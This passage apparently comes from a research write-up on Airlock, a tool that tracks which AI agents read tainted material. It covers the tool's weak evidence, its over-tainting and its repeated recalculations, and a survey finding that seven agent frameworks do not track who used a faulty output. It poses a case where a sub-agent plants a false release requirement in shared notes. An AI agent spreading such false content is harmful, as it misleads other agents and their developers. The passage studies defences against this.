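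This is weak evidence about protecting a repository, because Airlock did not enforce its decisions, the agents edited prose, and nobody attacked them. Airlock also marked 11 of the 22 entries on the message board as tainted, although only three contained outdated text. It tracks what agents read, not whether that material influenced them. An agent that opened a tainted document to repair it therefore became tainted too, and Airlock had to recalculate its response 23 times during the repairs. A team would need a way for a trusted person or test to declare repaired work clean.

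Zhan and colleagues also surveyed the documentation and code of seven frameworks and protocols, including AutoGen, CrewAI, LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and A2A. None tracks which agents used a faulty output. Several can cancel a task, ask for approval before a tool runs or return to a saved state. But if a sub-agent has put a false release requirement into the shared notes, the developer has to work out which agents read it or stop every agent.
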